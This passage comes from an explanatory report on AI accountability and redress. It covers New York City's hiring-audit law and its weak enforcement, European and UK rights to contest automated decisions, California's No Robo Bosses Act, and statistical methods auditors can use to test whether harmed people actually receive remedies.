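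DCWP reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff repeated the review for the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results.

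The Comptroller did not establish that all 17 potential violations were actual violations, and some companies may have had more than one. The sample also included only companies already known to have published an audit, so the findings don't cover those that had published none. Still, it is hard to explain why DCWP found 1 violation where the Comptroller found 17 in the same documents, unless DCWP's review was superficial. DLA Piper reports that DCWP's staff had not used the agency's own "Enforcement Workbook" or consulted the city's technology office when deciding whether there was a violation. DCWP had already testified to the City Council that it was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and that it had received no new resources to make up for this when the law passed.

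The Comptroller's staff also called 311, the city's general line for information and complaints, posing as people with complaints about hiring tools. DLA Piper reports that 75% of these calls were misrouted and never reached DCWP. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Timko and Schmidt add that the system recorded few of the calls as complaints about hiring tools.

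RiskTemplate's compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) says that three test calls reached the right agency, eight went to the state labour department and one went back to the employer. Those were apparently the only 12 calls, so the true share of misrouted complaints could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. Even 43% would be a serious failure for an agency that relied mainly on complaints to find violations.

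RiskTemplate counts two complaints about hiring tools in the two years. Misrouted complaints can explain part of this, but the law's design probably matters more. Applicants usually learn from the notice that an employer uses a tool. If the employer never posts a notice, they don't know there is anything to complain about, so the most serious violations may produce the fewest complaints.

DCWP responded that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training and record-keeping, more help from the technology office, and checks that employers renew their audits every year. It declined to investigate why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to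 investigate fully the potential violations that the Comptroller had identified. These refusals undermine its claim about compliance, since an agency that receives hardly any complaints and doesn't look for violations itself would see little evidence of them even if they were widespread.

DCWP's approach may be changing under Sam Levine, who became commissioner in January 2026 after running consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The early cases described in Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) involved matters such as hotel fees and delivery workers' pay, not hiring algorithms. By November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) listed algorithmic decisions among the commissioner's priorities and advised companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools. The agency also has more money and staff,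 and a new research and analytics division. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees.

### What the ratio leaves out

Even when an audit meets every requirement, an applicant may learn little from it about the employer they applied to. Suppose two employers use the same tool, and the supplier pools both employers' records. The figures below are invented.

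| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 500 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Employer B | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.40 |
| Both together | 550 of 1,100 | 520 of 1,100 | 0.95 |

Employer B can post the pooled ratio of 0.95, although its own ratio is 0.40. Its ratio might be lower because it set a higher cut-off than Employer A or adjusted the tool to look for different qualities. The required calculations also don't cover what its managers do with the scores, such as whether they ever interview someone the tool ranked low.

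The auditor also does not have to check whether the tool identifies people who can do the job. A program that chose applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1.00 in any large sample, so it would do well in a bias audit. An employer might reasonably want a tool that is both fair and accurate, but the published summary covers only one aspect of fairness.

The required calculations also leave out disability. A tool that analyses recorded interviews might give low scores to people who stammer, and the auditor could complete every calculation without discovering it. The notice must explain how to request a reasonable accommodation under other laws. But applicants may not realise they need one, because the notice lists the characteristics the tool assesses and doesn't have to explain how it assesses them.

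The law does very little for rejected candidates. In the earlier example with a ratio of 0.67, the tool selected 20 fewer women than it would have at the men's rate. The employer doesn't have to tell the rejected women that software screened them out, explain the decision or have a person reconsider it. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page lists a missing audit, a missing summary and a missing notice as grounds for complaint. If DCWP upholds a complaint, the employer may pay a fine and post the missing document, but the person who complained doesn't get an interview as a result.

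DCWP can do more for job seekers under other laws. Gibson Dunn describes a judgment DCWP won against an employment agency accused of charging illegal placement fees. The judgment included nearly $1 million in restitution and more than $2.2 million in penalties. The job seekers' losses were easier to calculate in that case because each person had paid a known fee. Nobody can say exactly which 20 women should have had an interview, but an employer could still review the rejected applications and invite the strongest candidates to apply again.

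### The case for a simple number

Supporters of the law can fairly reply that no single audit could cover all of this, and that a simple number is a good start. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* notes that the law was among the first in the world to require an independent bias audit of an algorithm, and that it makes employers account for how their tools treat the actual population of job seekers. The calculation takes little effort, and anyone can check the division. The auditor doesn't need to see inside the model, so a supplier can't refuse by citing trade secrets. Two auditors with the same records should also get the same ratios, which is much harder in a broader audit.

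The published figures have already helped researchers. Gerchick and colleagues could compare 116 audits because the law requires employers to post the same kind of ratio. An employer might also fix or abandon a biased tool to avoid publishing an embarrassing result, although outsiders would rarely find out.

The ratio is a reasonable measure, but the rules around it make the results less comparable than they look. One employer's ratio may come from its own applicants, another's from pooled records and a third's from test data. The city could improve this without requiring a much wider audit. Employers with enough applicants could publish a ratio from their own records, calculated at the cut-off they actually use. The city could collect the results in a public register and require large employers that publish no audit to declare that they use no covered tool. A false declaration would be a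 clear violation, whereas a missing audit today does not show whether an employer has broken the law.

Cunningham and Witt explain that Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, derives partly from New York's but requires written notices instead of bias audits. Legislators dropped an earlier provision that would have required employers to give the core reasons for an adverse decision. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions, whether or not anyone has audited it. A rejected applicant therefore has a stronger legal claim in Illinois than under Local Law 144, but still needs evidence of the effect. An impact ratio from the employer's own records would help show it.

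## What remedy means and what harmed people get now

An employer whose software wrongly screened out a job applicant could apologise and refuse to do anything more. Almost every company will say yes if an auditor asks only whether it "offers redress", so the audit criteria need to specify what a person should receive for each type of harm.

### Five forms of remedy

In 2005 the United Nations General Assembly adopted principles on remedies for victims of serious human rights violations. The principles list five forms of reparation. Most AI harms are milder than the abuses the drafters had in mind, but the list helps an auditor see which forms a company has left out. The AI examples are illustrations.

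| Form | What it does | An AI harm it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Restitution | Puts the person back in the position they were in before | An agency wrongly stops a benefit. It restarts the payments, pays the arrears and deletes the fraud flag |
| Compensation | Pays for losses that nobody can undo | The family lost its home while the payments were stopped |
| Rehabilitation | Provides medical, psychological, legal or social help | A chatbot encouraged a teenager to self-harm |
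| Satisfaction, which includes an apology | Admits what happened and repairs the person's reputation | Police searched someone in the street after a false facial recognition match |
| Guarantees of non-repetition | Change the system or rules that caused the harm | A hiring tool rejects everyone above a certain age |

One form of remedy often can't replace another. If the agency pays the family £3,000 but leaves the fraud flag on file, the next automated check may stop the benefit again. In hiring, full restitution is usually impossible because someone else now has the job.

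A settlement can combine several forms of remedy. *Digital Decisions, Tangible Consequences* (2026), a paper from the Egyptian digital rights organisation Masaar, describes a case against iTutorGroup, a tutoring company. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission alleged that the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. In 2023 the company settled for $365,000 and agreed to training, an anti-discrimination policy and continued monitoring. Divided equally among the more than 200 qualified applicants involved, the money would have come to less than $1,825 each.

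A fine is different because the money normally goes to the state. Facebook's $5 billion fine after the Cambridge Analytica scandal punished the company without compensating its users. Some definitions of remedy include fines, so an auditor should check what a company or researcher means by the word before comparing figures.

### Principle 31 as a set of audit questions

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, set out what states and companies should do about human rights. They aren't legally binding, but an auditor can use them as criteria. Principle 31 gives eight tests of whether a complaint channel outside the courts is effective. The last applies only to channels in which a company handles complaints about itself.

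| Criterion | What it requires | A question for the auditor | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | The people it is for trust it, and someone answers for its fairness | Can complaints staff overrule the team that runs the AI system, and have they ever done so? | Reporting lines, past cases, interviews with complainants |
| Accessible | People know about it and get help with barriers such as language | Can people whom the system refused find the channel from their refusal letter? | Letters, trials with real users |
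| Predictable | It has a clear procedure, a time frame for each stage and known possible outcomes | How often did the company meet its own deadlines? | Dates in the case log |
| Equitable | Complainants have reasonable access to information, advice and expertise | Did the complainant see the data and reasons that the reviewer saw? | The complainant's file and the reviewer's file, side by side |
| Transparent | It tells complainants about progress and publishes enough about its performance | Do the published figures match the case records? | A recount |
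| Rights-compatible | Outcomes and remedies respect human rights | Did the remedy match the harm, and did anyone have to give up the right to sue to get it? | Decisions and settlement agreements |
| A source of continuous learning | The organisation uses complaints to prevent further harm | After several complaints with one cause, did anyone fix the system and look for others affected? | Complaint categories, software change records |
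| Based on engagement and dialogue | The company consults the people it is for about its design and performance | What did the company change because of their advice? | Minutes, earlier versions of the procedure |

Most of the criteria concern procedure, and only the sixth deals directly with the outcome. A channel could be easy to find, prompt and polite while rejecting every valid complaint. An auditor therefore shouldn't add up the eight scores, because high scores for procedure could offset a low score for outcomes.

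The official commentary on Principle 31 also says that a company can't legitimately be the sole judge of complaints against it. It recommends dialogue and, where someone has to rule on the dispute, an independent third party. Many AI companies and public agencies review their own decisions first. An auditor can accept that as a quick way to correct obvious mistakes, but should check that a dissatisfied person can then go to somebody else.

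A low number of complaints doesn't show that a channel works, because complaints may be going astray, as they did in New York City.

### Rights in European law

European law gives auditors some binding criteria. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An automatic refusal of credit can be such a decision.

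An organisation can still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can insist on human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. In the third, the law must contain suitable safeguards, so a benefit claimant's exact rights may depend on national legislation.

The word "solely" leaves a large gap in Article 22. A company might have an employee click "approve" on 400 automated refusals a day and argue that Article 22 doesn't apply. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in 2023 by ruling that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. An article on British practice, published by the legal directory Chambers, advises employers that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the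 authority to change it. An auditor can check both conditions. In 2025 the United Kingdom changed its version of Article 22 to give organisations more freedom to automate decisions, while keeping a right to challenge them.

People also need to know why the system decided as it did. A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In a 2025 case against Dun & Bradstreet, the Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of how the system had actually used their data to reach the result. Handing over a complicated formula would not be enough. If Dun & Bradstreet claims that the details are a trade secret, it must show them to the data protection authority or a court, which decides what the customer can see.

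The GDPR also lets people claim compensation for financial or other damage caused by a breach of its rules. The EU's AI Act has no equivalent right to compensation, but it does add rights to complain and to receive an explanation.

Article 85 of the EU AI Act lets anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces it. The complainant doesn't have to be the person harmed, so a charity could complain about a tool used on people who are afraid to come forward. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but Article 85 gives the complainant no right to a ruling or a remedy. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority must also tell the complainant about the progress and outcome of the complaint. The Digital Services Act imposes separate complaint duties on online platforms.

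Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person the right to an explanation when an organisation makes a decision about them based on the output of most kinds of high-risk AI system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation, which the Act calls the deployer, has to explain the system's role in the decision-making process and the main elements of the decision. An employer might have to tell a rejected applicant that software ranked them 240th out of 600, that managers read only the top 50 applications, and what the ranking was mainly based on.

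Unlike Article 22, this right also covers decisions in which a human had the final say. But Article 86 doesn't require anyone to reconsider the decision after explaining it. People also have to know that AI was involved before they can ask for an explanation. The duty to tell them is among the high-risk rules that the EU has postponed to December 2027, and it is doubtful how much use Article 86 will be until then.

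### Automated discipline and dismissal in California

California's Senate Bill 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, is for people who already have a job. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, as Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) confirms. He had vetoed an earlier version in October 2025. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026).

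Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they rely on one primarily, a human reviewer must corroborate the decision with other information, such as a manager's evaluation, peer reviews or the personnel file. The worker must also receive a written notice. Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026), which summarises reporting by CNBC, lists its contents:

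- a statement that the employer primarily used AI in the decision
- a description of the employee data that the system used
- a human contact who can explain the decision further.

A warehouse worker would learn far more from the notice than from an unexplained dismissal. If it mentions attendance data, the worker can point out that the system counted approved medical leave as absence. But the contact's job is reportedly to explain the decision, which is less useful than having the power to reverse it.

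An employer can avoid the notice by saying the AI was only one of several factors. New York City's hiring law has a similar weakness. The word "corroborate" could also be a problem, because a reviewer looking for support for a dismissal may find some in almost any personnel file. An auditor should check whether reviewers also looked for evidence in the worker's favour, and whether they ever rejected the system's recommendation.

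Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because of compliance costs and possible penalties. The cost will depend on how many decisions need a review, but reading someone's file before dismissing them is a modest requirement.

### What followed 1,060 incidents

Legal rights don't show what harmed people actually receive. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) tried to find out by examining the AIAAIC repository, a volunteer-run public collection of AI incidents and controversies. The study covered all 1,060 complete entries submitted before December 2024.

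The researchers read the incidents and identified 671 with some tangible follow-up, such as a refund, a redesign or a serious investigation. They used a random sample of 200 of these to develop a coding scheme with ten kinds of response, grouped under four goals. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, then coded the incidents using the summaries and linked articles. On a sample of 200 incidents that people had also coded, the model correctly identified the type of response 87% of the time.

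| Response | Goal in the study | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | Acknowledgment | 51.0% |
| Investigation | Attribution | 33.7% |
| Legal action begun | Attribution | 16.6% |
| Content removed or product recalled | Remedy | 11.4% |
| Fine, prosecution, dismissal or other penalty | Remedy | 10.8% |
| Change to the AI's design or development | Reform | 10.6% |
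| Public outcry | Acknowledgment | 9.0% |
| Change to a law or policy | Reform | 7.5% |
| Compensation | Remedy | 6.1% |
| Product or feature discontinued | Reform | 4.4% |

An incident could lead to several responses or none. Overall, 54% involved some acknowledgment, 47% attribution, 25% remedy and 20% reform.

The study recorded a remedy in a quarter of cases, but its remedy category includes fines and product recalls, so harmed people did not necessarily receive anything. Compensation, the only response that gave harmed people money or other material help, followed 65 incidents. The payments ranged from €3,800, which a Milan court ordered Google to pay an entrepreneur over damaging autocomplete suggestions, to $10.5 million in relief from a background-check company and its subsidiary for people affected by inaccurate checks.

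In other ways the category is too narrow. The study groups apologies with denials and excuses under public statements, so we can't tell from its figures how often anyone apologised. It also has no separate category for reversing a wrong decision or helping someone recover, so a benefits agency that quietly restored a claimant's payments might not count as having provided a remedy.

The 6.1% is therefore a rough indication. If the model had wrongly coded 20 incidents as involving compensation, the true share would be 4.2%. The repository relies mainly on public sources such as news reports, which favour prominent cases and rarely mention private settlements. Some lawsuits were also unfinished. The figure also does not measure the remedy rate, the share of harmed people who receive a remedy, because each incident counts once whether it harmed one person or 10,000.

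AI companies made public statements in 489 incidents and provided compensation in 53, a difference too large for most of these problems to explain away. The people affected seldom had much influence over the result. They appear in the data mostly as critics and litigants. Users started legal action in 84 incidents, and affected people who weren't users did so in 27.

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why complaints stall. It covers 43 disputes in which people made specific demands of those who built, used or governed an AI system. The institutions responded in six main ways: they denied responsibility, denied or played down the harm, restricted people's ability to complain, defended the algorithm, avoided scrutiny, or delayed and made tactical concessions. Because the researchers chose well-documented and varied cases, the study can't show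 how common each response is, but an auditor could look for these six responses when reading complaint files.

Success was often partial or reversible. Pi and colleagues advise people to document harm early, find out which companies supplied the system, and frame a challenge in terms of their procedural rights instead of arguing only about the technology. They also advise keeping up the pressure after winning, since an institution may promise a change and never make it. Auditors should likewise check what the institution did after announcing a remedy.

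Auditors could learn much of this from harmed people directly. In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini surveyed 152 people who carried out AI audits or did closely related work, and interviewed ten leaders in the field. They recommended that auditors directly involve the people most likely to be harmed, and that the field develop standard ways of reporting and responding to harm, which suggests that neither was routine. The survey predates the AI Act and the enforcement of New York City's hiring law, so it describes an earlier period of AI auditing.

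### The UK committee's findings

On 14 September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that existing law doesn't adequately protect people from AI's risks to human rights. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), draws on more than 70 written submissions and ten hearings. It treats the right to an effective remedy as one of the three rights most at risk, along with equality and privacy.

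The committee found that people often don't know AI has affected a decision about them, and that those who do may be unable to find out why the system produced its result. Many regulators deal with some AI harms, but none coordinates the work, so some people have nowhere to get redress. The committee also criticised how freely powerful developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, which may be less able to spot or prevent the harm.

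The Joint Committee on Human Rights' summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), says that having a human in the process doesn't in itself amount to meaningful human involvement. Under the committee's proposals, organisations would have to state when and how they use AI systems that can significantly affect people. A single independent regulator would be the central place to raise concerns, with powers to set codes of practice and punish wrongdoing. For someone who has lost money, a power to order compensation would matter at least as much as those powers.

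The report contains 20 formal recommendations and 39 conclusions (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). The government's reply was due on 14 November, but it had not published one when campaigners wrote to the Prime Minister to complain. Their letter appears in Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), posted on 1 December. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* also notes that the deadline passed "with no commitments".

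Courts can apply existing law in the meantime. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published guidance on liability for accidental AI harms in England and Wales. But as Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) points out, the guidance isn't binding, and a claimant still needs evidence of what happened.

### When someone else holds the records

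The person making a complaint usually has a letter or a screenshot. Somebody else holds the other evidence that could prove the case, such as the input data, the score and the software version. In the iTutorGroup case, unusually, the applicant could get evidence herself. According to the commission's complaint, a rejected woman applied again with a more recent date of birth, left the rest of the application unchanged and was offered an interview. Her test worked because the rule was crude and she could change the one fact that mattered. Few people can run such a test on a benefit decision or a credit score.

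Some organisations have the records but refuse to share them. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to predict which social security claimants were likely to commit fraud. The government wouldn't reveal how SyRI used personal data. According to Chatham House, this made it extremely difficult for people to challenge their risk scores or the decision to investigate them. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ordered the government to stop using SyRI because the law behind it violated the right to private life.

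In other cases, the organisation that owes the explanation doesn't have the information. Article 86 of the AI Act places the duty on the deployer, but a council that rents software may see only a score. The supplier may hold the model and the record of which version was running that day, while a third company supplied the data. The phone company in the Austrian case could have told its customer that the credit check had failed, but Dun & Bradstreet knew how it had reached the assessment. Each organisation can then truthfully say that it can't give a full answer.

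The records may also be deleted before a harmed person needs them. Once the high-risk rules apply, deployers will have to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, but only if they control the logs. If a job applicant discovers after eight months that a tool wrongly rejected them, the employer may already have lawfully deleted the logs, unless another law required it to keep them longer.

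Independent reviewers who get the records don't always have the expertise to understand them. In a thesis on the British bodies that review public decisions, Alshehri identifies lack of expertise as an obstacle to reviewing automated decisions, along with lack of transparency and gaps in regulation. A tribunal might receive 2,000 pages of technical documents and still not know whether the software misread a claimant's income.

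Masaar proposes that a company's responsibility grow with its control over the system, its ability to foresee or limit harm, and its exclusive access to the evidence that affected people need. This seems fair, because otherwise a company could benefit from keeping people ignorant. The proposal would also give more responsibility to suppliers, who now often deal only with their business customers.

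An auditor can test whether an organisation can explain its decisions without waiting for the law to change. They can pick a refusal from ten months ago and ask the deployer for the data, score, software version, name of the reviewer and reasons. If the deployer has to ask its supplier, the auditor can check whether the contract obliges the supplier to answer, as the New South Wales government's tenders began to require. The contract should also require the supplier to keep the records for as long as the person refused can still appeal or sue.

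## How an auditor can test a remedy

*Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) recommends judging responsible AI by whether people can challenge decisions and get a remedy when a system harms them. To test this, an auditor has to start with everyone the system harmed and follow each case until the person receives a remedy or the case goes no further. An organisation can appear to meet the standard by publishing the share of appeals that succeed, but that figure leaves out the many harmed people who never appeal.

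### From 10,000 wrong refusals to 454 payments

Suppose faulty software causes an agency to wrongly refuse a benefit to 10,000 people. The figures are illustrative.

| Stage | Share of the previous stage | People |
|---|---|---|
| The agency wrongly refuses the benefit | | 10,000 |
| It tells them how to appeal | 60% | 6,000 |
| They appeal | 15% | 900 |
| It decides the appeal | 80% | 720 |
| It reverses the refusal | 70% | 504 |
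| It pays the money | 90% | 454 |

remedy rate = 454 / 10,000 = 4.5%

About half of those who appealed got their money, but under 5% of those harmed did. The agency could truthfully announce that it reverses 70% of the decisions it reviews, but it should have reversed all of them. All 10,000 people were entitled to the benefit, so each of the 216 appeals it rejected was another wrong decision.

Most people never appeal. The agency never told 4,000 of them how to, and another 5,100 knew how but didn't. Deciding every appeal correctly and paying everyone who won would help only 900 people, and telling everyone how to appeal without changing anything else would help 756. Once the agency knows the software was faulty, it could correct the refusals itself, so nobody would need to appeal.

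### Seven tests

The UN criteria describe a good complaint channel. An auditor can check what people actually get from one by testing each stage separately.

| Test | Evidence | Pass condition | Usual way to fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the people harmed | Decision logs, software versions, later outcomes, a random sample of refusals | The organisation can list everyone a known fault affected, and the sample reveals no large group missing from the list | Count only the people who complained |
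| Check that they were told | Letters as sent, delivery records, short interviews | Everyone in the sample received the reason, the deadline and usable instructions for appealing | Post a notice on a website or in an online account that few people open |
| File test complaints | Dated submissions and replies for every route | Each route leads to a proper decision within the promised time | Count an automatic acknowledgement as a reply |
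| Sample closed cases | A random sample from the full list of contacts, including withdrawn and informal complaints | No serious failure in a sample whose size the auditor fixed beforehand | Log awkward complaints as "enquiries", or tidy up the files once the auditor has chosen them |
| Decide cases again | The original evidence, without the original decision | Independent reviewers disagree with the organisation no more often than a limit set beforehand | Make the reviewers apply the organisation's own faulty rules |
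| Confirm that the remedy arrived | Payment records, corrected data, answers from complainants | The full amount arrived, and the error is gone from every record | Count a remedy as delivered when a manager approves it |
| Check that the system changed | Complaint categories, software change records, old cases rerun on the new version | The old cases now come out right, and the organisation has looked for other people affected | Write a report on the causes, or retrain some staff, and stop there |

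The auditor should settle the pass conditions before opening any files, because it is tempting to relax them afterwards.

### Finding people who never complained

In practice, the auditor has to estimate the figure of 10,000, and can do so by sampling. Suppose the agency refused 50,000 people. The auditor picks 400 of those refusals at random, and independent reviewers find that 80 of them, or 20%, were wrong. That suggests 10,000 wrong refusals overall. With a sample of this size, the true number probably lies between about 8,000 and 12,000, so the remedy rate is probably between 3.8% and 5.7%.

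This produces a number but not a list of names. To find the people, the auditor has to work out what caused the errors and search the logs for decisions with that cause, such as every refusal based on an income record more than a year old.

US health inspectors made this kind of estimate in the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). Under Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the public health insurance for older and some disabled Americans. Doctors often need the insurer's approval, called prior authorisation, before giving a treatment. The inspectors listed every refusal that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019, then randomly drew 250 refusals of treatment and 250 of payment, whether or not anyone had appealed.

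The inspectors estimated that 13% of the refused treatment requests met Medicare's coverage rules, so traditional Medicare would probably have approved them. That came to 1,631 refusals in one week, or 84,812 a year if every week was similar. The inspectors didn't single out decisions that involved AI, but the method would work equally well for those.

British banking provides evidence of what happens when organisations write to people who haven't complained. Between 1990 and 2010, firms sold about 45 million payment protection insurance (PPI) policies, which were supposed to cover borrowers' repayments if they fell ill or lost their jobs. Many were unsuitable for the people who bought them. The industry's regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), expected firms to identify recurring faults from the complaints they received and to consider contacting other customers who might have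 been affected.

The FCA's *Redress for payment protection insurance (PPI) mis-sales* (2014) reports that firms had sent 3.2 million letters to high-risk customers who had never complained. About 35% of the recipients then complained, and firms upheld about 90% of their complaints, compared with about 65% of other PPI complaints. At those rates, the letters would lead to about a million successful complaints.

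The firms chose these customers because they were at high risk, so the 90% doesn't apply to everyone who stayed silent, but it does show that silence is poor evidence of satisfaction. Letters don't reach everyone either, as about 65% of recipients didn't respond. If the agency in the example wrote to all 10,000 people, 35% appealed, and the rates at later stages stayed the same, it would pay 1,764 of them, almost four times as many as before but still fewer than one in five.

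For the same reason, an auditor can't use a sample of complaints, however large, to learn about people who never complained. An auditor who read all 900 appeal files in the example would still not know what happened to the other 9,100 people. Those who appeal may have lost more money, kept better records or had help from a relative, so the auditor can't assume that the rest resemble them. The auditor needs a separate sample drawn from everyone harmed.

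That second sample can also show whether people knew their rights. The auditor should read the letters the agency sent, not just the template, and ask some recipients what they understood. Even basic information is often missing. In a letter to the heads of consumer credit firms, the FCA reported that almost half of the firm websites it reviewed lacked required information about the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms. Some firms also did not tell dissatisfied complainants that they could go to the ombudsman, or did not clearly explain their decisions.

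### Sending test complaints

Financial regulators have long used mystery shoppers, who pose as ordinary customers and record what happens. Bdaily's *FSA publishes banking mystery shopper results* (2013) reports on 231 visits made to six large firms for the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor. The shoppers asked how to invest a lump sum, and the regulator had concerns about the advice in 25% of visits. In 11% of visits, the evidence suggested the adviser had recommended something unsuitable.

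An auditor can test a complaint channel in the same way, as New York State's auditors did when they called the city's complaint line. The advantage is that staff treat the complaint as real.

The clearest AI example is a test of how X, formerly Twitter, handles reports of fake nude images. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used AI to create nude pictures of five invented women and posted 50 copies from ten new accounts. They reported 25 copies through X's form for nudity posted without consent and the other 25 as copyright violations under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that obliges platforms to act on valid notices.

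X removed all 25 images in the copyright group within 25 hours, taking about 20 hours on average. It removed none of the images in the nudity group during the three weeks of observation. X temporarily suspended the five accounts that had posted the images in the copyright group, while the other five accounts received no penalty or message.

The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled. The copyright notices contained extra legal wording, because X had asked for more information after a brief notice in an earlier trial. The researchers also waited a week longer before sending them. But it seems unlikely that either difference explains a result of 25 to 0.

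An auditor who tested only the copyright route would have concluded that X removes such images quickly, but many victims can't use that route. The copyright in a photograph normally belongs to whoever took it, and someone whose face appears in a deepfake may own no rights in it. The copyright form also requires a full name and street address, and X passes the complainant's details to the person who posted the image. An auditor should therefore test every route separately, and check who can use each one and what burdens or risks it involves for them.

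Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request. The 2024 results may no longer describe how X behaves, and auditors can use the 48-hour deadline as the pass condition for a new round of tests. The news site Indicator compared reporting routes and found that people had to be logged in to report a deepfake on Bluesky, another social network, which is an obstacle for victims without an account.

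Test complaints can show that a route fails, but not how many real people it has failed. Investment Week's *FSA breaks mystery shopper promises* reports that the FSA went at least 18 months without any mystery shopping after promising to do more of it. The consumer group Consumer Focus called the gap surprising but accepted that mystery shopping may not provide "hard evidence". An auditor should use test complaints alongside a review of real files.

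### How many files to read

Suppose an auditor wants to be 95% confident of catching a failure rate of 5% or more. The calculation is the same as for the 300 test conversations with a chatbot. If 5% of the files contain a failure, the chance that 59 random files are all clean is

0.95^59 ≈ 0.048

If the failure rate is 5% or higher, an auditor who reads 59 files has less than a 5% chance of finding nothing wrong. With 58 files and a failure rate of exactly 5%, the chance is just over 5%. For a failure rate p, the auditor needs to read n files, where n is the smallest whole number for which (1 − p)^n is no more than 0.05.

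| Failure rate the auditor wants to catch | Files that must all be clean |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

A sample of 59 files is enough for an agency with 5,000 closed cases or one with 5 million, because the total number of files hardly matters as long as it is large.

A clean sample doesn't prove there are no failures. If the true failure rate is 2%, a sample of 59 files still has about a 30% chance of containing none. An auditor willing to tolerate one failure can read 93 files instead with the same confidence, but must decide this before starting, because adding files after finding a failure makes the test easier to pass than it looks.

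The calculation also assumes that the files are independent. In the test on X, all the copyright removals for one invented woman happened within minutes of each other, which suggests that X handled them as a batch. The 25 reports may therefore provide little more evidence than five would.

Small groups need their own samples. If 5% of appellants need an interpreter, a random sample of 59 appeals will include about three of them, far too few to show whether the agency treats them properly. An auditor who suspects a problem should draw another 59 files from that group alone.

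These calculations are not valid if the organisation chooses the files. As with incident records at AI companies, the auditor needs the full list, including contacts that staff never recorded as complaints. The FCA's *Complaint handling*, a review of 15 firms, advised firms to check how they defined a complaint and whether their systems could prevent staff from recording complaints accurately. An auditor can compare the list with emails, call recordings and letters from the same week to see what is missing.

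The auditor should also copy each file before the organisation learns which files are in the sample. In at least three of the American cases, the insurer reversed its refusal only after the inspectors asked for the records. The reversals helped the patients and doctors concerned, but an auditor who looked only at the latest version of each file would have wrongly recorded that the remedy worked.

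### Deciding cases again

A well-kept file can still contain a wrong decision, so an independent reviewer has to decide a sample of cases again. The American inspectors had medical coding and billing specialists check each refusal against the rules the insurer had cited. If the answer depended on whether the patient needed the treatment, a doctor followed a written procedure to review the medical records. If that doctor thought the treatment was necessary or wanted a second opinion, three doctors discussed the case and agreed on an answer.

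The review was careful, but it probably favoured the insurers. One doctor could confirm a refusal, but only a panel could find that an insurer had wrongly refused a treatment. The reviewers also relied on records the insurers supplied, and they knew that every case was a refusal. An auditor could mix in some approvals and hide the original decisions from the reviewers to avoid influencing them.

The rules a reviewer applies matter as much as the choice of reviewer. One insurer refused a CT scan because the patient hadn't had an X-ray first. The insurer's own criteria required the X-ray, but Medicare's rule on CT scans has no such general requirement. A reviewer who applied the insurer's criteria would have confirmed the refusal. The inspectors judged that the scan was medically necessary, but the government's guidance was too unclear for them to tell whether it would allow the insurer's extra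 requirement.

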